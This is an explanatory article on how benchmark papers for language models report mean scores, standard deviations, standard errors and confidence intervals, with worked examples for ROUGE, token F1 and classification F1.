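# Mean scores and standard deviations in language-model benchmarks: what the spread across examples shows

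## What does an average benchmark score leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a language model can do and to compare models. The items may be exam questions, documents to summarise, programs to repair or detective stories to solve. Each item is called an *example*, and the model's score on it, usually a number between 0 and 1, is a *per-example score*. A *run* is one pass of the model through every example.

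In a multiple-choice test, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, so they need finer marking. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, describes graders, often language models, that follow a written rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), each of 615 questions has a list of equally weighted criteria. A language model judges whether the answer meets each one, and the per-example score is the fraction met, so an answer that meets six of eight criteria scores 0.75. Summarisation benchmarks often use ROUGE, a family of scores based on how many words or word sequences a model's summary shares with a human-written reference.

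The main reported score is nearly always the *mean*, the sum of the per-example scores divided by the number of examples. Every example counts equally, whether easy or hard. When a model takes the benchmark several times, researchers average its scores twice. In *MARCA*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026) asked each model 52 web-search questions three times, averaged the 52 scores within each run, and then averaged the three results.

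A model could get a mean of 0.75 on the business questions by meeting three-quarters of the criteria on every question, or by meeting all the criteria on three-quarters of the questions and none on the rest. For that benchmark, the researchers also report the share of questions on which an answer meets every criterion. An answer that meets seven of eight criteria counts as 0.875 toward the mean but as zero toward this share.

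### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each summarise the same five documents. Model A's summaries score 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, while Model B's all score 0.50. Both means are 0.50, so a leaderboard that lists only means would show a tie.

The *standard deviation* quantifies the difference between them by measuring how far scores typically lie from their mean. For model A, the calculation first squares each score's distance from the mean of 0.50, so that distances above and below the mean do not cancel out.

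| Document | Model A's score | Distance from the mean | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.16 |

The squares add up to 0.40. Dividing by 4, one fewer than the number of scores, gives the *variance*, 0.10. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, 0.316, which is on the same scale as the scores. Dividing by 4 corrects for the fact that five scores lie slightly closer to their own average than to the average the model would reach over a great many documents. Some software divides by 5 and gets 0.283, but with thousands of examples the two results are practically the same. For model B every distance is zero, so the variance and standard deviation are both 0.

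If the scores track quality, these two models would be very different to work with. Model A would summarize one document excellently and another almost uselessly, and its user would have to check every summary because the average doesn't show which ones failed. Model B's summaries would all be middling. The better choice depends on the job. If a summary saves work only when it scores 0.70 or more, model A delivers two useful summaries out of five and model B none. If a summary scoring below 0.40 does harm, as it might in a hospital, model A does harm twice and model B never does. The five scores come from a single run, so model A's standard deviation of 0.316 describes differences between documents. It doesn't show whether model A would score 0.10 on the first document again, which is a question of stability.

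Near-ties of this kind appear in published results. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* (Naemi and Sahafi, 2025) tested 16 models on summarising 30,000 hospital notes. When the task was to extract key passages, Gemma-3-27B had a mean ROUGE-1 score (which counts shared single words) of 0.736 with a standard deviation of 0.173, and GPT-4o had a mean of 0.731 with a standard deviation of 0.012. If these figures are right, Gemma's scores varied widely, with many below 0.60, while nearly all of GPT-4o's were within a few hundredths of its mean. The 0.012 is somewhat suspect, though, because the other fifteen models' standard deviations on ROUGE-1 range from 0.056 to 0.173, and GPT-4o's own on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, is 0.137.

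Averaging over several runs also hides variation between attempts at the same example. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models each attempted 100 programming tasks five times. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too small a gap to show which model is better. Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for Astra. But it earned full marks on all five attempts for only 9 tasks, against 15 for Astra. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* concludes that Opus would be better for users who can collect and check several attempts, and Astra for users who need one attempt to be right.

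### How precise the average is

Model A's mean of 0.50 comes from five particular documents, and five others would have produced a different mean. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which brought standard statistical methods to language-model testing, treats a benchmark's examples as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible examples. The printed mean is then an estimate of the average over that whole population, which is the quantity of interest. Like Miller, *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses, criticizes researchers for mostly treating a benchmark score as an exact measurement and printing it with no error bar.

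The *standard error* estimates how much the mean would typically vary from one sample of examples to another. For independent examples, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of examples. Model A's is 0.316 divided by √5, or 0.141. The standard error falls as examples are added because unusually high and low scores offset each other more fully in a larger average. Quadrupling the number of examples halves it. The standard deviation does not shrink in this way. If model A summarised 5,000 similar documents, its scores would still range from poor to excellent, but we would know its average far more precisely.

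Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of questions about different passages. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has several questions per passage. Its standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when Miller accounted for this grouping.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the mean, usually calculated as the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard errors. For model A, this gives 0.50 ± 0.28, or roughly 0.22 to 0.78. The 95% means that if someone repeatedly drew new sets of documents and built an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average.

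The multiplier 1.96 assumes that the mean follows a bell-shaped curve and that there are enough examples to estimate the spread well, and five are too few. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, warns against this method for samples under about 30. The textbook correction for five scores replaces 1.96 with 2.78, which widens model A's interval to 0.11 to 0.89, most of the scale. Model B's standard error is 0, so either multiplier gives an interval from 0.50 to 0.50, even though five identical scores don't prove that a sixth would match them.

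Where no simple formula fits, analysts often use the *bootstrap*. A computer redraws the examples with replacement many times, recomputes the score each time, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The researchers did this for the 615 business questions, with 500 redraws.

All of this assumes that the reader cares about examples beyond those in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The standard error computed above measures uncertainty in generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the model's own variation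 from run to run.

### What "±" can mean after a score

Many papers print a score in the form 0.55 ± 0.03, but the notation doesn't specify what the second number is. Medicine has had the same problem for decades. Macaskill (2018), in *Standard deviation and standard error*, gives the example of 505 patients on a blood-pressure drug. Their pressure fell by 7.8 units on average, with a standard deviation of 8.4 and a standard error of 0.37. A doctor who mistook 0.37 for the variation between patients would expect nearly everyone to improve by about the same amount, but some patients' pressure rose.

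In benchmark papers, the number after "±" may be the spread across examples, meaning the standard deviation of the per-example scores within one run. For example, Naemi and Sahafi report 0.736 ± 0.173 and state that they calculated the standard deviation across the 30,000 notes.

The standard deviation reported with a mean score may instead measure the spread across runs. Almeida and colleagues computed each model's standard deviation from its three run averages. Their 0.837 ± 0.062 for GPT-5.2, on English questions with direct web access, therefore shows how much the model's average over all 52 questions varied between runs. It doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 did equally well on all 52 or failed some completely.

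The third common meaning is the standard error of the mean. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, draws its main charts with bars of one standard error either way. *MoMHa* (2026) also prints standard errors in its tables, but divides by the square root of the number of trials, so readers can't tell from the label "standard error" alone what the sample size counts. Arawjo objects that bars of one standard error either way capture the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers tend to take them as near-certain limits. Some papers instead print a 95% interval after the ± sign. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for example, gives 67.3 ± 4.7 for Claude Opus 5.5, where 4.7 is 1.96 standard errors.

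The number after the ± sign depends heavily on whether a paper reports the standard deviation or the standard error. Suppose a model averages 0.50 on a benchmark of 1,000 independent examples, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.3 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.0095, so one paper could report 0.50 ± 0.3 and another 0.50 ± 0.0095 for the same scores. The 95% interval for the mean is about 0.481 to 0.519. A reader who mistook 0.3 for the standard error would calculate an interval from below 0 to above 1 and conclude that the benchmark had measured almost nothing. Mistaking 0.0095 for the standard deviation would instead suggest that the model scored almost the same on every example.

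*L2-Bench* (2026) runs each of its 1,000 language-teaching tasks three times. The standard error of its mean score depends on the variation between tasks and the variation between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the second source of error, while more tasks reduce both.

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) is unusual in reporting all three quantities for one benchmark, a detective board game adapted into 37 questions with answers marked from 0 to 3. The standard deviation of the per-question scores was 0.89, and dividing by √37 gave a standard error of 0.15. Five repeat runs of the two main models gave a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.08. A single-run average on this benchmark could therefore be correctly reported with ± 0.89, ± 0.15 or ± 0.08, depending on which quantity is meant. For the total uncertainty of such an average, Leelawat and Griffin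 combined the standard error and the run-to-run standard deviation by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives 0.17.

The reporting checklist in *MoMHa* recommends that authors make clear whether an error bar is the standard deviation or the standard error. When an error bar is unlabeled, a reader can sometimes infer which one it is from the size of the benchmark. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so on 1,000 independent examples the standard error cannot exceed about 0.016. A "± 0.2" on such a benchmark must therefore be something else, most likely the standard deviation across examples.

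The method does not always show what a ± figure means. On its methods page, Epoch AI reports that an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.55 ± 0.03 over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, but does not say there what the 0.03 is. It cannot be the spread across examples, because right-or-wrong marks that average 0.55 have a standard deviation of about 0.50. It could be one standard error, as in Epoch AI's charts, or the run-to-run spread, since an average over this many questions can easily shift by two or three hundredths between runs.

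## How is the spread of ROUGE and F1 scores computed?

The spread across examples is the standard deviation of the per-example scores. ROUGE and token F1 score each example by comparing the model's output with a *reference*, an answer or summary that a person wrote, and counting what the two texts have in common.

### Scoring one output

The reference "the cat sat on the mat" and the output "the cat lay on the mat" have six words each and share five: "the" twice, "cat", "on" and "mat". The number of matches for a repeated word is the smaller of its counts in the two texts, so the output "the the the the the the" would share two words with the reference.

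*Precision* is the fraction of the output's words that match the reference. *Recall* is the fraction of the reference's words that the output matches. Here both are 5/6. An F1 score combines them with the *harmonic mean*, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

For the cat sentences this gives 0.83. If the model had written only "the cat", precision would be 1 and recall 2/6, and F1 would be 0.50, where an ordinary average would give 0.67. Precision is the number of matches divided by the length of the output, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference, so the formula simplifies to:

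F1 = (2 × matches) / (length of output + length of reference)

The three most common ROUGE scores and token F1 all fit this formula. They differ in what they count as a match.

| Score | What counts as a match | Matches | Lengths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | a single word | 5 | 6 + 6 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-2 | a pair of neighbouring words | 3 | 5 + 5 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | a word in the longest common subsequence | 5 | 6 + 6 | 0.83 |
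| Token F1 | a single word, ignoring "a", "an" and "the" | 3 | 4 + 4 | 0.75 |

ROUGE-2 is lower than ROUGE-1 because one changed word breaks two pairs, "cat sat" and "sat on". ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence*, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the cat sentences it is "the cat on the mat".

Unlike ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L is sensitive to word order. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), which introduced these scores, compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two outputs, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both outputs share three words with the reference, so their ROUGE-1 scores are equal. Their ROUGE-2 scores are also equal, since each shares only the word pair "the gunman". ROUGE-L gives the first output 0.75 and the second, which reverses the meaning, 0.50.

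ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and Lin originally defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone. He designed them for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), an annual evaluation in which systems wrote summaries of a set length, so a system could not gain much recall by writing more. Current packages usually report F1, which also penalises padding. Recall and F1 can differ considerably for the same outputs. In results a GitHub user posted from the program files2rouge, average ROUGE-1 recall was 0.489, precision 0.290 and F1 0.348.

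Token F1 is nearly the same calculation as ROUGE-1 F1. The official scoring script for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, first puts both answers in lower case, strips punctuation and deletes "a", "an" and "the". That leaves "cat sat on mat" and "cat lay on mat", which share three words out of four, so token F1 is 0.75. If the script kept the articles, token F1 would be 0.83, the same as ROUGE-1 F1.

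ROUGE programs also have options for cleaning text. Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), a Python package that reproduces Lin's original program, can cut off word endings such as "-ing" before matching. It leaves out the original's option to remove about 600 common words, partly because the list included the names of days and months. A program that ignored "the" and "on" would give the cat sentences a score of 0.67. The package also has two versions of ROUGE-L, one that treats the whole text as a single sequence and one that matches sentence by sentence.

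These settings affect comparisons between papers. The GitHub user who got 0.348 from files2rouge got 0.335 from another package, nlp, on the same texts, so a difference of 0.01 between two papers' ROUGE-1 scores may come only from their software.

With the settings fixed, rescoring the same output always gives the same ROUGE-1 score. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, contrast this with language-model graders, which may score the same summary differently the second time. The scoring step therefore adds no noise to the spread of ROUGE scores, although running the model being tested again may produce a different summary and so a different score.

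### Choosing the reference

People summarise the same document in different words, and ROUGE rewards only the words in the reference. Here is the output "the cat lay on the mat" scored with ROUGE-1 against three references that describe much the same scene:

| Reference | Matches | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | 5 | 0.83 |
| a cat slept on the doormat | 3 | 0.50 |
| a feline rested on the rug | 2 | 0.33 |

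Some benchmarks supply several references per example, so the software must reduce several scores to one. For the cat output, the best score is 0.83 and the average is 0.56. Lin's program used a third method, called *jackknifing*, which leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score among the rest, and averages the results. The best score for the cat output is 0.50 when the first reference is left out and 0.83 when either of the others is left out, which gives an average of 0.72. Lin wanted a fair comparison with human summarisers, whose own summaries were the references. A person's summary can be scored only against the references that other people wrote, so the program also scored machine summaries against one fewer reference at a time.

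Software packages differ in how they combine scores when an example has several reference texts. The SQuAD script takes the best score. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* documentation describes a choice between best and average, and PyTorch's Ignite library averages by default. Under either rule, each example contributes one score to the mean and standard deviation.

Most summarisation datasets have only one reference per document, so the score depends on who wrote it. *References Matter* (2025) measured this effect on three collections with several human summaries of each document. One collection has 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each, and every summary was scored against the other ten, using the best match. Within a single article, the gap between the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores averaged about 35 points out of 100 for the human summaries and less than 20 for the summarisation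 systems' outputs.

The researchers then tested whether the choice of reference summary changes how systems rank. For each article they drew one human summary at random as the reference, then ranked 20 systems by average score. They repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings with *Kendall's rank correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.51 for ROUGE-1, 0.56 for ROUGE-2 and about 0.63 for ROUGE-L. A correlation of 0.51 means that two rankings disagree about the order of roughly one pair of systems in four. Some pairs of ROUGE-1 rankings had a correlation slightly below zero. The average was 0.86 for BLEURT, which uses a trained language model instead of matching words.

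Agreement was almost perfect on a different collection, 489 news documents from DUC 2004, where the average correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.99. *References Matter* suggests that the strict length limit of 75 characters made the rankings stable, but there are simpler explanations. The collection has nearly five times as many documents, so chance differences between references average out more fully. Only four models were ranked on it, and their ROUGE-1 scores were well apart, from 37 to 48. The same four models scored between 35.9 and 37.5 on the 100 news articles, where a small shift could reorder them.

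More references make ROUGE rankings more stable. On the 100 news articles, best-match ROUGE needed five to ten references to match the ranking stability that BERTScore, another model-based metric, had with one. Averaging scores over the references gave more stable rankings than taking the best score, especially with many references. Neither remedy is possible when a dataset has a single reference, and *References Matter* advises using model-based metrics in that case.

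The standard deviation also depends on how the references are worded. A model could write equally good summaries of every document and still get a wide range of ROUGE scores, because some references happen to share more of its vocabulary than others.

### From a list of scores to a standard deviation

Once every example has a score, the rest of the calculation is the same for ROUGE and token F1:

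standard deviation = √( sum of (score − mean)² / (n − 1) )

where n is the number of examples. The SQuAD script gives the following scores for five answers. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage can't answer, and for these the only correct response is an empty one.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | the cat lay on the mat | 0.75 |
| Paris | Paris | 1 |
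| in 1969 | 1969 | 0.67 |
| Marie Curie | (empty) | 0 |
| (no answer in the passage) | (empty) | 1 |

The mean is 0.68. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.672. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.41, and dividing by 5 instead gives 0.37. The two figures for model A in the first section, 0.316 and 0.283, differ for the same reason.

By default, NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, divides by n, while pandas, a Python library for data tables, divides by n − 1. The choice matters most for the run-to-run spread, which researchers often compute from three runs. With three runs, dividing by n gives a standard deviation 18% smaller than dividing by n − 1.

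Empty answers have a larger effect. In the table, the empty reply to the Marie Curie question scores 0 and accounts for more than two-thirds of the sum of squared distances. A researcher who left it out as a technical failure would report a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.17, instead of 0.68 and 0.41.

The same thing happens in larger benchmarks. If 95 out of 100 summaries each score 0.60 and the other five are empty and score 0, the mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.13, all of it due to the five empty summaries. A paper that reports a standard deviation therefore needs to state how it treated empty outputs, refusals and outputs that the software failed to read.

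### What scoring software returns

A researcher who runs a standard package usually doesn't see the score for each example. The SQuAD script, for instance, stores a token F1 for every question but prints only means, multiplied by 100, for all questions together and for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

Google's rouge-score has an *aggregator* that applies the bootstrap. Dočekal (2024) copied its code into a scorer for Czech news summaries, where the steps are easy to follow. The aggregator resamples the examples 1,000 times, takes the mean each time, and reports three percentiles of those means: *low* (2.5th), *mid* (50th), and *high* (97.5th). Low and high are the ends of a 95% confidence interval for the mean.

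A sample calculation in the code shows how this differs from a standard deviation. Two outputs have ROUGE-1 F1 scores of 0.80 and 0, and the aggregator returns a low of 0, a mid of 0.40 and a high of 0.80. It does not return the standard deviation of the two scores, which is 0.57. With only two examples, the interval is as wide as the gap between the scores.

The code computes mid as the median of the 1,000 resampled means, although a comment in the code describes it as "always the mean". The difference is tiny on a benchmark of ordinary size. With 1,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.3, mid is typically within about 0.0004 of the mean of the scores. But because the draws are random, scoring identical outputs twice can change the fourth decimal place of the printed result, even though the per-example scores are the same.

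Many researchers use Google's code through a wrapper that Hugging Face (2020) distributes. By default, the wrapper runs the aggregator, keeps the mid value of F1 and discards low and high, so the user gets one number per metric with no indication of uncertainty. If the option `use_aggregator` is set to false, the wrapper returns the F1 of every example instead, and the user can compute the standard deviation in one line of code. The files2rouge program prints a 95% interval beside each average, but no standard deviation.

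### Recovering the spread from a published interval

If a paper gives only a confidence interval, a reader can often calculate the standard deviation across examples from it. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean, so its full width is 3.92 standard errors. Dividing the width by 3.92 gives the standard error, and multiplying that by the square root of the number of examples gives the standard deviation.

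Lin's *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, also from 2004, allows a check on this method. Lin asked how many documents an evaluation needs, using 142 news documents that 12 systems had all summarised for DUC 2001. For one system, R, he drew a random sample of summaries, averaged their ROUGE-1 scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. He then cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the averages and recorded the width of the remaining range as dCI. He did this for samples of 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 136 documents.

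System R's mean ROUGE-1, with one reference per document, was about 0.40 at every sample size. The interval around it shrank:

| Documents in the sample | Width of 95% interval | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.557 | 0.142 |
| 6 | 0.234 | 0.146 |
| 66 | 0.070 | 0.145 |
| 136 | 0.048 | 0.143 |

The widths come from Lin's paper. The last column is our own calculation, which applies the conversion above to each row. It is approximate because it assumes that the averages follow a bell-shaped curve. The estimate barely changes down the table, although the interval becomes more than eleven times narrower. A sample of one document involves no averaging, so the 0.557 in the top row is the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of system R's individual scores.

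The conversion assumes that the bootstrap and the usual formula give similar intervals. Soboroff tested both on search engine scores in *Computing confidence intervals for common IR measures* and found that their intervals contained the true average about as often as they should, except when a search engine performed extremely poorly. He didn't test summaries, but ROUGE averages are also means of bounded per-example scores.

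Lin's figures also show a smaller spread with more references. The same conversion gives system R a standard deviation of about 0.14 with one reference per document and about 0.12 with three. That fits with the effect of reference choice, since a summary that matches one person's wording badly has two more chances to match someone else's. Lin found that ROUGE-1 needed 86 documents with one reference, or 71 with three, before its correlation with human scores was statistically significant after allowing for the uncertainty in the correlation.

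### Why classification F1 has no spread across examples

F1 is also a common score for *classification*, where the model assigns each example a label, and the shared name can cause confusion. Suppose a model has to flag hospital notes that mention a drug allergy. It flags ten notes, eight correctly (*true positives*) and two incorrectly (*false positives*), and misses four others that mention an allergy (*false negatives*). Precision is 8/10, recall is 8/12, and F1 is 0.727. In the simplified formula, the matches are the 8 correct flags, and the two lengths are the 10 notes the model flagged and the 12 it should have flagged.

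Classification F1 uses the same formula as token F1, but it counts whole examples instead of words within one answer. An answer can have its own precision and recall because it contains several words. A single hospital note is only a correct flag, a wrong flag, a miss, or a note that the model rightly did not flag, so there are no per-example F1 scores from which to compute a standard deviation.

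Averaging per-note scores does not give the F1. If each correct flag scores 1 and each wrong flag or miss scores 0, the average over those 14 notes is 0.57, while the F1 is 0.727. Notes that the model correctly left unflagged have no defined F1, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0. If the test set had 100 notes and the other 86 counted as 1, the average would be 0.94, which is the fraction of notes that the model handled correctly. If they counted as 0, the average would be 0.08.

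### Micro and macro averages

When there are more than two labels, researchers average F1 in different ways. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, work through a test of 100 examples with three classes:

| Class | Examples | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.308 |
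| 2 | 74 | 70 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 19 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.833 |

*Micro F1* adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all the classes and computes one F1 from the totals. When every example has exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro F1 equals the fraction of examples that are correct, which is 0.87 here. Micro F1 no longer equals that fraction when an example can have several labels or none, as in *multi-label* tasks such as assigning diagnosis codes. *Mitigating bias in multilabel medical text classification* sums the counts over labels in the same way and points out that the most frequent labels dominate the result.

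*Macro F1* is the unweighted mean of the three class scores, 0.689. Class 1 has only 7 of the 100 examples but a third of the weight, so its low score pulls macro F1 well below micro F1.

A second formula is also called macro F1. It averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the table above it gives 0.691, almost the same as the first formula. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the second formula never gives a lower result than the first and that the difference can approach 0.5.

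Their most extreme example has 10,200 cases, 100 in class A and 10,100 in class B. The classifier labels every A correctly but also labels 10,000 of the B cases as A. Its precision is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, and its recall is 1 for A and 0.01 for B. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so the first formula gives 0.02, which suits a classifier that is right 2% of the time. The second formula gives 0.505, because precision and recall each average 0.505 across the two classes.

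The choice of formula can also reverse a comparison. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raises its score from 0.50 to 0.55 under the second formula but lowers it from 0.49 to 0.48 under the first. They recommend the first formula and ask researchers to at least state which one they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the second is harder to interpret, because it multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every other class and so cannot be split into a contribution from each class.

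### Uncertainty without a per-example spread

Classification F1 still has a margin of error, since a different test set would give a different score. The bootstrap can estimate this margin without per-example F1 scores. It repeatedly resamples the labelled examples, counts the true positives, false positives and false negatives in each resample, and computes F1 from those counts.

The standard error of an F1 score can also be computed with a formula. Takahashi and colleagues derived one for micro F1 and one for each kind of macro F1, using the *delta method*, which estimates how small random changes in the counts affect the final score. For micro F1 with one label per example, the standard error is that of a proportion, √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100) = 0.034, and the 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.94. For macro F1 the standard error is 0.065, nearly twice as large, and the interval runs from 0.56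 to 0.82. The extra uncertainty comes mostly from class 1, whose score is based on very few examples.

Working back from this interval to a standard deviation, as with Lin's, would be a mistake. Multiplying 0.065 by √100 gives 0.65, which is too large to be the standard deviation of 100 scores between 0 and 1. The 0.065 describes how macro F1 as a whole varies between samples, not the spread of anything across the 100 examples.

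By the same approach, the F1 of 0.727 for the allergy notes has a standard error of about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.94. The interval is wide because only the 14 notes that the model flagged or should have flagged affect the F1 score. Adding thousands of allergy-free notes that the model correctly leaves unflagged would not narrow the interval.

The formulas work badly on small test sets. Takahashi and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each setting and checked how often the 95% interval contained the true macro F1. When one class made up 80% of the data, the interval contained the true value 79% of the time with 25 examples, 91% with 100, and 94% with 500.

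A large test set can also give a misleadingly narrow interval when its examples are not independent. Takahashi and colleagues applied their formulas to four classifiers that assign sleep stages to 30-second windows of brain recordings. With about 59,000 windows, the interval for the best classifier's macro F1 was only 0.801 to 0.809, and it did not overlap with any of the other three. But the recordings came from just 62 people, and windows from the same person resemble each other. The formula treats the windows as independent, so the uncertainty about how the classifier would do on new people is probably larger than the interval suggests. The grouped questions in DROP had the same problem. The bootstrap can account for this grouping by resampling whole people instead of single windows.

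Researchers use both methods, sometimes in the same paper. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* applies the formula to F1 and uses 1,000 bootstrap samples for its other measures.

A "±" after a classification F1 cannot be the spread across examples, so a paper needs to state what the "±" measures. After a macro F1, it could be the standard deviation of the class scores, which is 0.33 for the three classes above.

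## Why do benchmark papers print a standard deviation beside the mean?

Benchmark papers print a standard deviation for several purposes, and no single standard deviation serves them all. Some authors use it to describe how uneven a model's scores are. Others want to show that a model behaves consistently or that a result is repeatable. A standard deviation also lets readers compute a standard error, and conference organizers use checklists to ask authors for some measure of variation.

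### Describing the scores

Naemi and Sahafi report a mean score of 0.736 for Gemma-3-27B, with a standard deviation of 0.173. The standard deviation shows that the model's scores vary widely between hospital notes, which the mean alone would not show. A chart of every score would show more, but a table of 16 models has no room for one.

If a paper also gives the number of examples, the reader can work out the standard error. For Gemma, the standard error is 0.173 divided by √30,000, or 0.001, if the notes are independent.

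Without a printed standard deviation, it is much harder to judge how precise a mean score is. *WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 image and video generators on 320 cases, each requiring pictures of the successive stages of a process, such as assembling an object. Its main results list scores of 72.8 out of 100 for GPT-Image-2.5 and 66.2 for GPT-Image-2, without any measure of spread. If 72.8 is a plain average over the 320 cases, its standard error could be as high as 2.5 points, which would happen if every case scored either 0 or 100. If the case scores instead had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error would be 1.1 points.

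A standard deviation over runs gives a different standard error. Almeida and colleagues' ± 0.062 for GPT-5.2 is the standard deviation of three run averages, so dividing it by √3 gives a standard error of 0.036. This estimates how far the three-run average may be from the average of a great many runs on the same 52 questions. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

### Showing that a result repeats

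Machine-learning results depend partly on chance, since training usually starts from random values and a language model often picks each word by a weighted random draw. *Error bars*, a page of the University of Edinburgh's machine-learning course notes, suggests reporting the standard deviation of performance across several separately trained versions of a model. It recommends this over the standard error because the standard deviation indicates how far a future version's performance will typically be from the average.

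Most language-model benchmarks involve no training, so researchers rerun the finished model instead of retraining it. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 1,975 sentences from 500 radiology reports. The models had to find the sentences that compare a scan with an earlier one, then label the change as improved, worsened or absent. The researchers scored both tasks with classification F1, which has no spread across examples, so any ± had to come from another source.

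In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word and is meant to give the same output every time. To test the effect of chance, they switched to random sampling and ran each model five times, each with a different *seed* (the number that starts the random-number generator). The standard deviations of F1 ranged from 0.09 to 0.51 percentage points on the first task and from 0.15 to 0.70 on the second. The researchers describe the scores as "highly stable" and conclude that their evaluation is robust to the randomness of sampling.

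The evidence supports that conclusion, but other changes affected the scores much more. On the second task, MedGemma-27B scored 1.65 points higher with greedy decoding than its average over the five random runs, more than twice its standard deviation of 0.70. Qwen2.5-32B had the smallest standard deviation on the first task, 0.09, but its F1 with greedy decoding rose from 87.5 to 91.8 when the prompt included three worked examples instead of none.

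Testing on a different set of reports could also change the score. Wang and colleagues resampled the test cases with the bootstrap, and Qwen2.5-32B's F1 on the second task was 83.2, with a 95% interval from 80.5 to 85.8. That interval implies a standard error of about 1.35 points, nine times the standard deviation of 0.15 across the model's five runs.

Chance can also enter through a model's inputs. *DiffVP* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on chest CT scans by comparing each patient's scan with one that shows no abnormality. The pairing is random, so a different draw could change the report. The paper's supplementary material presents means and standard deviations over five seeds as a stability analysis.

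The paper's own tables give single figures, even for the scores that guided a design choice. The researchers gave their system 16 units of extra visual input instead of 8 because 16 scored 58.16 on BLEU-1 (another word-overlap metric) and 8 scored 57.98. On two other metrics, 8 did slightly better. A standard deviation over seeds would help a reader judge whether the 0.18 gap could be chance.

Some papers report the standard deviation to show how consistent the grader is, rather than the model under test. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan et al., 2026) studied how models translate idioms when given a wrong explanation of them. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, rated from 0 to 3 how well each translation conveyed the meaning. It rated each translation 20 times, and the study kept the most common rating. An appendix lists variances and standard deviations as a guide to the grader's "consistency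 and reliability". They don't measure the stability of the translating models, which ran with greedy decoding.

### What conference checklists ask for

Reproducibility checklists give authors another reason to print a measure of variation. One from McGill University includes items for a mean or similar figure, a measure of variation such as error bars, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), written for a leading conference on language processing, has similar items for results that involve several experiments.

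NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced its own checklist in 2021. According to Recht's *standard error of what now* (2025), the first version had a single question about error bars, with the random seed as its example of what might vary. The 2023 version also accepted other information about statistical significance, and in 2024 the question gained a long paragraph of guidance.

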